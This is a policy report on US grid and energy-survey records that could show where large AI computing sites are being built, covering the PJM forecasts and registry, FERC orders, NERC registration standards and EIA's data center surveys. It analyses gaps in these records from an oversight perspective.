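| Identity | Customer name or facility owner, site location | The same |
| Use | Type of load, whether a data center is part of a campus | The same, plus whether the project is new or an expansion |
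| Power | Total capacity, demand in the first month and the most recent month, expected maximum | Total capacity, expected demand in the first month, expected maximum |
| Progress | Date of commercial operation | Contract status, permits, deposits, expected start date, probability of materializing |
| Contract terms | Length, minimum demand, exit fees | The same |

For an investigator, the most useful item may be an existing customer's demand in the most recent month, because it shows how much power a particular site actually used. PJM also plans to have utilities update the same file in 2027, marking additions, delays and cancellations. PJM would then have a history of each project as well as a yearly snapshot.

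Developers often have utilities sign nondisclosure agreements. PJM now requires utilities to ensure these agreements let them share all relevant information with PJM, as far as state law allows. A utility that leaves something out must explain why, and PJM may reject or discount its request. This gives utilities a reason to press secretive customers for answers.

The template still has no line for a tenant, so the name on it may be a landlord's or a subsidiary's, as in Texas. The manual also calls for the type of data center, but only "if known". This information might distinguish AI from ordinary cloud computing.

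The template also includes the project number of any related transmission project. Utilities present these projects to PJM committees, which post the slides online. Anyone with the completed template could therefore link a customer's name to a specific substation, but outsiders have only the slides.

The state regulator can comment before the utility submits its request. The utility must report any feedback and have the regulator confirm that the account is accurate, but it doesn't have to follow the advice. If the regulator doesn't respond, PJM treats the review as waived. PJM discloses whether a review took place but not what the regulator said, although the regulator can present its views at the subcommittee's meeting.

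### Which projects count

PJM divides the requested demand into firm and non-firm. Firm demand needs a financial commitment, such as collateral, plus one of three things:

- an electric service obligation, which binds the customer to build its facility and pay for service;
- a construction commitment, which means that the utility is building or has budgeted for the necessary equipment and the customer has contributed to the cost;
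- a long-term commitment to supply the power.

Only firm demand can count in the years that a capacity auction covers, though non-firm demand may count in later years. POWER Magazine reported that PJM used a similar test for its 2026 forecast, requiring a service obligation or construction commitment for projects due within three years and reducing the demand counted from later projects according to their likelihood of completion.

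Utilities must also ask customers that lack either type of commitment whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, inside or outside PJM's region. The Texas law covers only requests within Texas. If a customer doesn't answer, PJM counts its request as a duplicate. If a utility reports a possible duplicate without giving the number of sites, their locations and the megawatts involved, PJM removes the request from consideration. These terms are stricter than those in Texas, but the utility still depends on the customer's honesty and only has to report to the best of its knowledge.

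PJM then compares the utility's total with an independent forecast. In 2026 it hired the consultancy Charles River Associates, which produces a central estimate and a range around it. PJM averages the central estimate with a figure that reflects the state regulator's feedback, and includes the utility's total in the average only if it is within the consultant's range.

Suppose a utility requests 3,000 MW for 2030, the consultant estimates 2,000 MW with a range of 1,500 to 2,500, and the regulator's feedback implies 2,400 MW. The utility's figure is above the consultant's range, so PJM adopts the average of 2,000 and 2,400, or 2,200 MW. This may well be a better forecast, but it doesn't correspond to any list of sites, so an observer can't use it to tell which projects PJM considered likely.

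### What outsiders can see

PJM must aggregate or anonymize information about particular sites and customers before releasing it, according to its slides on *Manual 19* (2026). But utilities have to present their requests in public and provide a document describing their methods. In the 2025 round, PJM also posted a spreadsheet of all the capacity and demand that utilities had requested (Gledhill 2025, *Large Load Adjustment Discussion*).

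The public documents from earlier rounds vary in how much detail they give. Dominion serves northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. In a January 2026 letter to PJM, Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, said the data center industry's demand peaked at 4 GW in 2025. He gave requested peak demand for the industry as a whole, which does not help to locate a site.

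Dominion has the underlying information. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, reported that 7 of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72% of demand that year. If that share applies to the 4.2 GW of billing demand that Dominion expected, the seven average about 430 MW each and the other 47 average about 25 MW each. The seven are presumably big cloud companies and data center landlords.

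AEP, which serves parts of Ohio, Indiana and West Virginia, gave somewhat more detail. Its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) divided the request by state and by type of customer (data centers, industry and cryptocurrency). AEP included only customers that had signed an agreement with it.

PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, listed behind-the-meter data centers separately in its submission for PJM's 2025 forecast, which showed 7,485 MW of ordinary data centers by 2033, 960 MW behind the meter and 250 MW of cryptocurrency mining. The behind-the-meter figure is easy to trace, because Talen Energy announced in 2024 that it had sold Amazon a campus of up to 960 MW beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant, which is in PPL's area. Removing names does little to hide a project that is the only one of its kind and that the company has already announced, though it works much better for an ordinary 200 MW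 building.

The most detailed example became public in January 2026, when FirstEnergy gave the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission a copy of its latest submission to PJM. FirstEnergy's *Electric Load Forecast Accountability* (2026) covers 34 data centers, 7 industrial projects and a stadium in the company's territories across several states. Together they would have about 9,000 MW of capacity by 2030, and FirstEnergy expected them to draw about 7,950 MW of that at the summer peak.

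The public version replaces names with labels. "Customer 1 - datacenter" is in a zone that covers much of northern Ohio. Its capacity rises from 20 MW in January 2026 to 100 MW that June and 200 MW in December 2028, and FirstEnergy expects it to use 90% of its capacity. A reporter could compare that schedule with local construction news and land records. A match would be only a lead, since several projects could have similar schedules, but the schedule is far more specific than ERCOT's public totals.

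Such documents also need careful reading. One of FirstEnergy's summary sheets shows 900 MW in each of five zones in 2034 and nothing in those zones in any other year. Four of the zones belong to other companies. This is almost certainly a spreadsheet error, which would add 4,500 MW of nonexistent data centers to any total for 2034.

The Pennsylvania regulator had also asked FirstEnergy for its contracts with customers above 50 MW and a list of those customers. FirstEnergy answered confidentially. State regulators may therefore hold better evidence about a project than PJM does.

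FirstEnergy does ask about tenants when it decides which projects to include. Each project needs a signed study agreement, a deposit and a score of at least 5 points. Secured tenants are worth 5 points, and so is a signed electric service agreement. A project can also reach 5 with control of its land (1), all its building permits (2) and a realistic site plan (2). The company subtracts a point if the customer is still considering other utilities' territories.

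FirstEnergy may therefore know that a building has a tenant, but the score records this only as a yes or no. A building can also qualify without a tenant, in which case even private contracts may not yet name an end user.

PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) allowed any reasonable forecasting method for the 2025 round, so utilities could choose projects differently. AEP's request included load backed by signed agreements, while FirstEnergy's included load that had passed a points test, so a reader can't safely use the requests to rank the two territories by actual construction.

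PJM also checks for acknowledgment of a project in the media, a press release or a regulatory process. The manual allows other proof for commercially sensitive projects, so secrecy makes a project slightly harder to verify but doesn't keep it out of the forecast.

### The registry and FERC's October order

In July 2026, PJM's board proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. Aton reported that the registry would track each customer's location and service area, and whether the customer had its own power supply. PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry that matched large loads with new power plants, but the board concluded that this would not do enough to cover the expected generation shortage. A voluntary registry would also have been a poor way to find hidden computing, because companies that wanted to hide it could have chosen not to register.

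The board wanted the registry so that PJM could reduce demand during shortages. From June 2027, PJM could have curtailed power to large loads without their own generation before taking its usual pre-emergency measures, and would have paid them for it. To do this, PJM would have needed to know where each customer was. Customers would also have had a good reason to declare any generators they owned.

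FERC rejected most of the wider plan on October 9. It thought the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC also turned down PJM's proposals for interim service and for customers to bring their own new capacity.

FERC probably accepted the registry. Breslin (2026) reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that FERC had blocked the most controversial parts of the plan, but that a big change was still coming to how the grid tracks and manages very large new users. This is consistent with FERC accepting the registry without the curtailment rules, but does not confirm it.

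If PJM goes ahead, the registry's main advantage will be that it could include every new customer above the threshold. The forecast template includes only projects that utilities put forward, so a project that scores 4 points at FirstEnergy is left out. But the registry's three reported fields don't show what the computers are for, and the registry would exclude existing data centers. Without the curtailment rules, customers also have less reason to report their own generation, and PJM has less reason to check.

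The reported plan doesn't specify who would file the registry entries or who could read them. Utilities would probably file them, because they already supply the forecast data and deal with the customers. PJM would probably keep site-level entries confidential, as it does for the forecast. Neither the template nor the registry is aimed at 49 MW sites, although a site of that size could support a frontier training run.

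PJM may yet get something closer to a queue for large loads. In November, in response to orders FERC sent to all grid operators in June, it proposed studying large-load and generator requests together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM would need details of individual load requests to do that. The public can already look up proposed power plants by name, so the important question for outside observers is whether PJM would publish the loads the same way.

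The US Department of Energy has also asked for better tracking. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department told FERC in an October filing that PJM could assign costs more fairly by continuously tracking whether projects entered service or were delayed, reduced or canceled. The department was concerned about electricity bills, but the same record would help an investigator exclude canceled projects.

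### Speculative and duplicate requests

Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) describes "ghost projects", in which a developer submits requests to several utilities while looking for a site. Developers do this because an early request costs little compared with a data center, and a place in line may be valuable if power becomes scarce. Some developers intend to build at only one of the sites, while others hope to find a tenant later and may never build.

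In February 2026, Dominion told Virginia's regulator that data centers had requested about 70,000 MW (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). That is nearly three times the utility's record peak of 24,678 MW for all customers, and more than 17 times the data center peak it served in 2025. The comparison does not prove that most requests are speculative, because construction takes years and the market is growing quickly. But Dominion's requests alone are about equal to the 70 GW of new large loads that PJM forecast for its whole region by 2038.

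AEP Ohio provides better evidence because developers there responded to a change in the utility's terms. It introduced a data center tariff with an 85% minimum demand charge, which makes customers pay for most of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. Its large-load forecast then fell by about 57%, from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Some of the lost demand may have come from real projects that moved to a cheaper utility, so 57% is not an exact measure of speculation.

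The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks the forecast is still at least 3.3 GW too high. It argues that AEP treats speculative requests as guaranteed load, contrary to PJM's stricter method. If the association is right, no more than 9.7 GW of the original 30 GW belongs in the forecast. Manufacturers have an interest in a low forecast because they pay more when PJM buys more capacity, while AEP has some interest in a high one because it earns money by building lines.

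PJM had intended to take offers from September 30 for the backstop procurement, a planned emergency purchase of generation. It postponed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. By November, utilities across PJM had lowered their large-load forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might shrink as a result from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

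The purchase was meant to cover the gap between expected demand and supply, so a modest drop in expected demand could account for the 91% fall even if most of the data centers were real. If nothing else changed, the forecasts fell by about 6.2 GW, less than a tenth of the 70 GW that PJM expected by 2038. That is still equivalent to six 1 GW campuses, removed from the forecasts without anyone stopping construction.

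In November, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor urged PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They argued that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars. PJM's forecast could therefore change sharply because of a dispute over who pays, and anyone using it to measure construction would misread the change.

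The Pennsylvania PUC reported that the state's electricity consumption fell by 0.24% in 2025. But Pennsylvania utilities expect industrial use to grow by an average of 18.56% a year over five years, mainly because of data centers and other large loads. If that rate compounds, industrial use will more than double in that time. New data centers may still have opened in 2025, since savings elsewhere could have offset the electricity they used, but most of the expected growth had not happened yet.

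A queue is therefore an unreliable guide to where anyone is building. If each developer applies at three sites but will use only one, and half of the projects never go ahead, only one request in six leads to a data center. Secret projects are also harder to spot, because their applications look much like the speculative ones.

If a customer requests 300 MW at each of three sites but will build only one, PJM aims to discount the duplicate requests in proportion, which means counting about 100 MW at each site. This makes the total correct, but an investigator can't tell from the forecast which site will get the 300 MW data center. PJM can depart from equal shares if one site has cleared hurdles that the others haven't, such as permits or financial commitments. An investigator would want the same facts.

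A customer's commitments are therefore a better sign that a project is real than the size of its request. AEP Ohio's remaining 13 GW is more informative than its original 30 GW, because customers now have to pay to stay on the list. Texas did the opposite when it dropped its proposed nonrefundable fee. Counting only committed projects gives later warning, since a real project stays off the firm list until its developer signs a contract or pays for equipment. For a site that connects to the grid, this should still happen well before the chips are running.

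PJM's revised manual also provides for a yearly comparison of past submissions with actual demand, where data are available. PJM will publish the results each spring. Over several years, they should show which utilities' forecasts turn into real electricity use, which could help an investigator decide how seriously to take each utility's next request.

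## Federal grid rules and the national reliability register

The United States has no national list of data centers waiting for power, mainly because the Federal Power Act splits authority over electricity. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants. Power plants sell wholesale, so FERC was able to write the national procedures behind today's public generator queues in 2003. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that regulators have long treated data centers, which buy power for their own use, as retail customers, like factories and refineries, and left them mostly to the states. A national list would have to combine the files of hundreds of utilities working under different state rules.

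### The Energy Secretary's directive

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to the transmission grid. The proposal set a threshold of 20 MW and suggested studying large loads together with power plants. Such a rule could have put load queues in a common format, as FERC's earlier rules did for generator queues.

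The threshold was also low enough to matter for AI, since 20 MW of Rubin chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days.

Wright argued that connecting a large load is part of transmission service, just as connecting a power plant is, and that it directly affects wholesale rates. States would have kept their authority over retail sales and siting. Wilson and Li write that many people expected FERC to respond with a proposed national rule.

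### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC instead issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. These are PJM, MISO in the Midwest and part of the South, SPP in the central plains, and the operators in California, New York and New England. Each order gave the operator and its transmission-owning utilities 60 days to justify their existing rules for large loads or explain how they would fix them. FERC said it would consider extensions of up to 90 days for operators that were preparing reforms.

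Wilson and Li think this approach will hold up better against legal challenges from states, because FERC already had authority over all six operators. But those operators serve only about two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. The orders don't cover ERCOT, much of the Southeast or most of the West outside California. The six operators may also each collect different facts.

The orders suggest a definition of a large load. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, describes it as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts (kV). It excludes data centers co-located with power plants, which PJM is handling in a separate case. Operators may propose their own definitions.

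FERC borrowed most of this definition from SPP but left out two useful parts. SPP's definition includes increases at existing sites, while FERC mentions only new customers. SPP also covers loads of 10 MW or more if they connect at 69 kV or below, so a 20 MW data center counts as a large load in SPP on a 69 kV line but not on a 115 kV line.

The orders also apply to data centers only indirectly. They regulate the transmission service that an "eligible customer" receives on behalf of a large load, and that customer is usually the utility or another company that supplies the power. A data center can be the eligible customer itself only where state law or the utility lets it buy transmission separately from the rest of its service. In most cases, then, a utility would make the formal request to PJM, and the data center would appear in the supporting information.

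### What FERC wanted PJM to learn

FERC claimed exclusive authority over the engineering studies that determine which new lines and equipment a large load requires. It argued that the cost of these upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. It also made a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff, the official book of PJM's rates and terms, was unfair because it had no clear process for studying large loads.

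The order asks PJM to explain why its tariff should not include:

- a nonrefundable application fee, and further commitments as a project advances;
- data about the characteristics of each large load;
- disclosure to PJM of any "substantially similar" pending requests for the same customer;
- a deadline of 60 to 90 days for the study.

The disclosure of similar requests resembles one that ERCOT proposed for Batch Zero, which FERC cites as a precedent. It would help PJM remove duplicate requests only if PJM can tell when two requests come from the same customer. A developer that sets up a separate company for each site might argue that these companies are different customers. The order specifies disclosure to PJM, not to the public.

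Some companies that build and use data centers support stricter entry requirements. FERC cites Amazon, Microsoft and the developer Crusoe among those who argued that clear timelines, costs and readiness requirements would deter speculative requests. Such requests slow the studies that serious projects need. These companies have less reason to want their own applications published, since competitors could read them.

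FERC was also concerned that PJM can't adequately monitor large loads once they are running. It suggested requiring hourly forecasts, live readings, and instruments such as phasor measurement units, which record changes too fast for ordinary monitoring equipment. SPP already requires live data and this kind of instrument for its large loads.

These readings could reveal the sudden swings in demand that distinguish training from serving users. But SPP also prohibits a large load from changing its demand by more than 20 MW per minute unless SPP directs otherwise. A data center might comply by using batteries to smooth the swings, which would make training harder to recognize from the grid.

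The public would mainly learn about costs. Wilson and Li report that the orders push operators to post network upgrade costs on their websites, so that other customers can see what they might have to pay for. A posting that identifies a substation in need of a large expansion could lead a researcher to the site, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

### The November replies

All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to the investor newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). The timing fits the longest extension FERC offered, which would have ended on Sunday, November 15.

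PJM proposed studying loads and power plants jointly, as described in the previous section. Howland reported that the other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. Cost transparency is the closest of these to public disclosure, but it concerns the price of connecting a project more than the identity of the applicant. Publishing a queue of load requests was not a main theme of the replies.

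Other plans from two grid operators come closer to tracking computing sites. In September, MISO proposed to define a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment (Howland, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, 2026). To apply that definition, MISO would need to know how much of a site's power goes to computers, which is more informative than the site's total demand but still would not distinguish AI from other computing.

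The other plan is PJM's registry of large customers. FERC has approved it, and utilities will have to report customers of 50 MW or more, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a news digest from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒.

FERC could still ask for more than the operators have offered. In June, Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But FERC's stated concerns are reliability and fair rates. It could justify a public queue because applicants need to know who is ahead of them, as they do in the generator queues, but it would have more trouble justifying a question about whose AI models a building will run.

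### Why NERC wants to register data centers

NERC's authority comes from a separate part of the Federal Power Act, which makes reliability standards mandatory for the high-voltage grid. The standards apply in Texas and in regions without a FERC-regulated grid operator, so a NERC register could cover far more of the country than FERC's six orders. In April 2026, NERC (2026) presented its registration plan to ERCOT's large-load working group.

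Data centers can disrupt the grid by disconnecting all at once. When the voltage dips, their protective equipment may switch the computers to backup power within moments, leaving the grid with more generation than demand. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 GW of demand, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). That is close to the 4 GW peak that Dominion reported for its entire data center industry in 2025.

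NERC had no direct way to prevent this because it did not register data centers as such. This spring, NERC (2026) issued an alert about computing loads that required action from utilities and grid operators, which had to get the necessary information from their customers.

FERC moved to change this on July 16, six days before the Virginia event. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by December 31, along with rules for registering the companies responsible. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

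### Who would have to register

NERC's first draft, in April, would have come closer to identifying the users of the computers. It created a "Computational Load Entity", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes as an end user that receives power for computing, or a company that hosts such end users. This definition included tenants, but it did not guarantee that every tenant would appear in the register, because it also covered hosts and because "end user" meant a user of electricity.

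After receiving comments, NERC (2026) published a revised version on August 19 with two new types of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation by an employee of the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy, defines the owner as the company that owns and maintains a computing site and the operator as the company that operates it (Brinckman, 2026). These companies therefore have to register themselves and can't rely on the utility to do it.

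A site qualifies if it mainly contains computing equipment, has a total connected load of at least 50 MW, and gets its power through equipment connected at 100 kV or above. NERC counts a site's connections together, so a site can't avoid the threshold by dividing its supply among several. The definition covers AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining and other data center work, so a cryptocurrency mine that switches to AI would stay in the same category.

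Both the federal proposals that began at 20 MW ended up at 50 MW:

| Rule or proposal | Minimum size | Connection | Type of customer or site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary's directive, October 2025 | 20 MW | Transmission grid | Large loads of any kind |
| SPP's rule, which FERC accepted in January 2026 | 50 MW | Above 69 kV | New or increased commercial and industrial loads |
| SPP's rule for lower voltages | 10 MW | 69 kV or below | The same |
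| NERC's first draft, April 2026 | 20 MW | 60 kV or above | Customers with at least 1 MW of computing |
| FERC's suggested definition, June 2026 | 50 MW | Above 69 kV | New commercial and industrial customers without co-located generation |
| NERC's revised draft, August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV or above | Sites that mainly contain computing equipment |

Brinckman's slides give the basis for NERC's choice of threshold. NERC counted 41,827 MW of active data center load and expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. The 50 MW and 100 kV limits would cover 86% of this, and raising the size limit to 75 MW, as in Texas, would reduce that to 80%.

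Covering 86% of capacity may well be enough for grid reliability. But the remaining 11,274 MW is equivalent to more than 500 sites of 20 MW, each large enough for the 90-day training run described above. Most of that capacity probably serves ordinary computing, and much of it is in older buildings where cooling the newest chips would be difficult. Even so, a developer looking for a site that NERC does not register would have many options.

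The 86% is also a share of the load that NERC knew about. NERC based the estimate on responses to its alerts and on Aterio's commercial database of data center locations. A site missing from both sources would also be missing from the total, so the figure can't show what share of hidden computing the register would find.

### What data the companies would supply

NERC (2026) published three draft standards for these sites in August. Brinckman's presentation shows that much of their language comes from existing standards for power plants and transmission companies.

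| Standard | Subject | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001-1 | Connection, studies and modeling | Data for connection studies, and computer models of the site's electrical behavior |
| CLO-002-1 | Operations and communications | Operating data for grid operators, and reliable communication with their control rooms |
| CLO-003-1 | Protection and monitoring | Coordination of protective equipment, and recordings of disturbances |

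The models serve much the same purpose as those ERCOT requires for Batch Zero. Engineers might use them to estimate how much of a site's demand comes from computers and how much from cooling. The disturbance recordings would help engineers work out why a data center disconnected, and detailed ones might show the fast swings in power demand typical of training. None of the three subjects requires information about tenants, chips or AI models.

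NERC might eventually have a reliability reason to ask what kind of computing a site does. If a tenant switches a building from serving users to training models, the building's demand could become much less steady even if its peak stays the same. NERC plans further standards on how computing sites perform during disturbances, and these could include a duty to report major changes in workload. But NERC could instead limit the swings in demand, as SPP does, and let the company decide how to comply.

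### Where FERC's review stands

The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). The thresholds were still 50 MW and 100 kV, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

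FERC has not yet decided on the proposal. In August, Brinckman estimated that approval would come in the first quarter of 2027. Each standard has its own implementation plan, so companies may have to start supplying different kinds of data at different times.

### What a public register could reveal

NERC publishes the name of each company in its compliance registry and the functions it is registered for. If NERC lists computing companies the same way, anyone will be able to look up who owns and operates large computing sites. That would be the clearest public record of its kind in the United States, since Texas and PJM publish totals or anonymized projects.

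A register also avoids the speculative and duplicate entries that fill the queues, because a company registers only if it owns or operates a real site. The disadvantage is that a company may not register until the site is nearly ready.

The register would also include existing sites, which the Texas governor's audit and FERC's suggested definition leave out. If someone converted an aluminum smelter into a data center, the new operator would have to register once the site mainly contained computers, even if it never asked the utility for more power. A company determined to hide could refuse to register, but the utility would still see the site's demand, and NERC's standards are legally enforceable.

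NERC has expanded its registry to new kinds of company before. After consulting the solar industry and others in 2023 and 2024, it proposed a new category for owners and operators of power plants that its existing criteria did not cover. A registered name may not reveal who is behind a power plant, because investors often create a separate company for each one. A data center owner could do the same, and the register would then list a name with no obvious connection to the parent company.

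A registry organized by company may list a well-known cloud provider only once, whether it operates two large sites or twenty. The public would learn that the provider runs large computing sites, which it could already have guessed, but not where they are or how much power they use. An unfamiliar name would be more informative, since it could be the first sign of a new builder.

Even a complete entry might name only the site's operator. An AI developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider would have no duty to register, however much of the site's power its models used, so it could stay out of the record, as in Texas.

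## Federal energy surveys of computing facilities

NERC needs a reliability reason for each question it puts to a data center. EIA has more freedom, because collecting energy statistics is its purpose. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires owners and operators of facilities "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to give EIA the information it prescribes. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley relied on this clause in a March 2026 letter urging EIA to survey data centers every year (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

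The clause covers companies that only consume energy. For example, EIA's catalog of forms includes a standby survey of coal use that selected manufacturing plants would have to answer. A cloud provider that runs a large building is also clearly a major energy consumer. An AI developer that rents chips there neither owns nor operates the building, so EIA would probably have to ask the provider about the developer.

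A second law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, controls how EIA may use this power. A federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency normally allows 60 days for public comment, then sends the form to OMB and allows at least 30 more. If it skips these steps, it can't penalize anyone for refusing to answer. OMB can approve a form faster in an emergency, and EIA first tried to get approval that way.

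### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

In January 2024, EIA asked OMB for emergency permission to survey cryptocurrency miners. The price of Bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which gave miners a reason to run more machines, and EIA argued that the extra demand could strain the grid during a cold winter. OMB agreed within days. EIA then told 82 mining companies that they had to file a new monthly form, EIA-862, for six months.

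The form covered each cryptocurrency mine's location, electricity supplier and consumption, along with its machines and their combined computing rate. A similar form for AI data centers would show roughly how many accelerators each site held, which no American energy record shows today.

Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Texas that February. They said the survey was rushed and invasive, Kearney later reported for Reuters. Their main legal argument was that EIA could not skip public comment because there was no real emergency. The judge temporarily blocked the survey a day after they sued. Within about a week, EIA agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with an ordinary comment period.

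The government therefore kept nothing from the survey. EIA still had its national list of 137 mines, which it had compiled from other sources.

The dispute ended over procedure, and the court did not rule that EIA lacked the power to ask miners about their machines, so EIA could still use the 1974 act to survey AI data centers. But an agency that suspects a hidden buildout can't count on a fast mandatory survey. It would have to persuade a judge that waiting a few months for comments would cause harm, and an industry's rapid growth was not enough to do that in 2024. Texas avoided this problem by passing a law that specifically required a register of miners.

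### The pilots of 2026

EIA moved more slowly with data centers. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Kearney in March 2026 that the first surveys were "a data exploration exercise" and that a main survey would come later.

On March 25, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data center energy use. It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA had identified 196 companies operating data centers in these places and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site.

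This design works for testing a questionnaire, but it can't be used to count computing capacity. A company with thirty buildings in Northern Virginia could describe only one of them. EIA could also send forms only to companies it knew about, so a builder that had kept its project secret would not have received one.

The pilots were voluntary because EIA ran them under a general clearance from OMB, which let it test new questions without seeking approval for each test as long as nobody had to answer. In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said it would use the first results to refine its questions, then run a second round in at least three more states. It had asked for the first responses by May and expected to finish both rounds by September 30.

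The letter describes the topics in more detail than the announcement did:

- annual electricity consumption and on-site generation, including behind-the-meter power;
- the type of data center, its floor area and its year of construction;
- cooling systems;
- power usage effectiveness and "server metrics".

EIA planned to give each site only some of these questions, depending on where it was.

These answers would make estimates of chip numbers from electricity use more accurate. Suppose a site uses 526,000 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 60 MW. If its overhead ratio is unknown, the computers might use 36 to 57 MW of that, based on the range Maksimov reported. If the operator reports a ratio of 1.2, the computers use 50 MW. Annual consumption is also a better measure of the work a site has done than the peak demand on an application. If "server metrics" include a count of accelerators,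 EIA wouldn't have to infer the number of chips from power.

Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no response rate or results released by EIA as of late November. The federal pilots were voluntary, so a company that wanted to keep a project quiet had little reason to respond. Most operators in Texas ignored a mandatory state survey, so a low response to the pilots would not be surprising.

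### What the senators asked for

Warren and Hawley sent their letter on the day EIA announced the pilots. They asked for a mandatory annual survey of data centers and other large loads, with public results. EIA's reply met some of these requests and left others unresolved.

| The senators' request | EIA's reply of April 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | EIA planned a mandatory survey after the pilots |
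| Reporting every year | No commitment on frequency |
| Data centers that make their own power | The pilots included on-site generation |
| Hourly, annual and peak consumption | The pilots included annual consumption |
| Energy used by AI servers compared with ordinary cloud computing | The pilots included data center types and server metrics, but the reply did not mention this comparison |
| Electricity prices, deposits and the cost of grid upgrades | Not among the topics listed |
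| Public access to the information | No commitment to publish information about individual sites |

The comparison of AI servers with ordinary cloud computing would have been especially useful, because the grid records mostly lack it. An annual figure for each site's AI servers would show which buildings had switched between the two, even if their total demand stayed flat. EIA's data center categories may not show this, since an operator could truthfully describe a building full of accelerators as a cloud facility.

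Hourly consumption data would also have helped to show whether a site was mainly serving users, though they are too coarse to show the rapid swings in power use during training.

Warren's office presented EIA's reply as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). This was somewhat premature, because EIA had written only that it "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey, and the proposal that followed in November did not settle whether the survey would be mandatory.

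### Form EIA-872

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, using a new form, EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News, the survey would collect data from every American data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA plans to run the first survey in 2027, asking about the previous year. The public has until January 26, 2027, to comment.

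EIA's 1 MW threshold is far below the 50 and 75 MW thresholds in the main grid rules. Even with Rubin chips, a site that small would need more than a year to perform 10^26 operations. A developer couldn't realistically hide a frontier training run by staying under EIA's limit, because it would have to divide the work among dozens of sites and connect them well enough to train one model.

EIA also counts design capacity, so a half-empty building still qualifies if its owner designed it for 1 MW of computers. 商傳媒 reports that a facility can be a whole building or a clearly separate part of one, and the definition includes cooling and backup power equipment. Several buildings that share power and cooling count as a campus, so a company shouldn't be able to avoid the survey by dividing a campus into small, separately named buildings.

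The form is poorly suited to early warning because it covers energy that data centers have already used. A site that switches on in January 2027 would first report that year's consumption in the 2028 survey. By the earlier arithmetic, a 75 MW site with Rubin chips could complete about fifteen training runs of 10^26 operations before its operator had a full year of consumption to report. Grid applications are less reliable, but they can provide information years before the machines start.

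EIA's notice describes the survey's subject as energy consumption and the related physical and operational characteristics of data centers. The notice doesn't list the questions, according to Voltgrid News. The pilots suggest what EIA might include, but it doesn't have to keep questions that companies found difficult or objectionable. People outside the industry can therefore use the comment period to ask for counts of accelerators or a separate figure for AI servers.

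#### Will companies have to answer?

No one is required to file the form yet because OMB has not approved it. Voltgrid News found nothing in the notice on whether filing would be mandatory.

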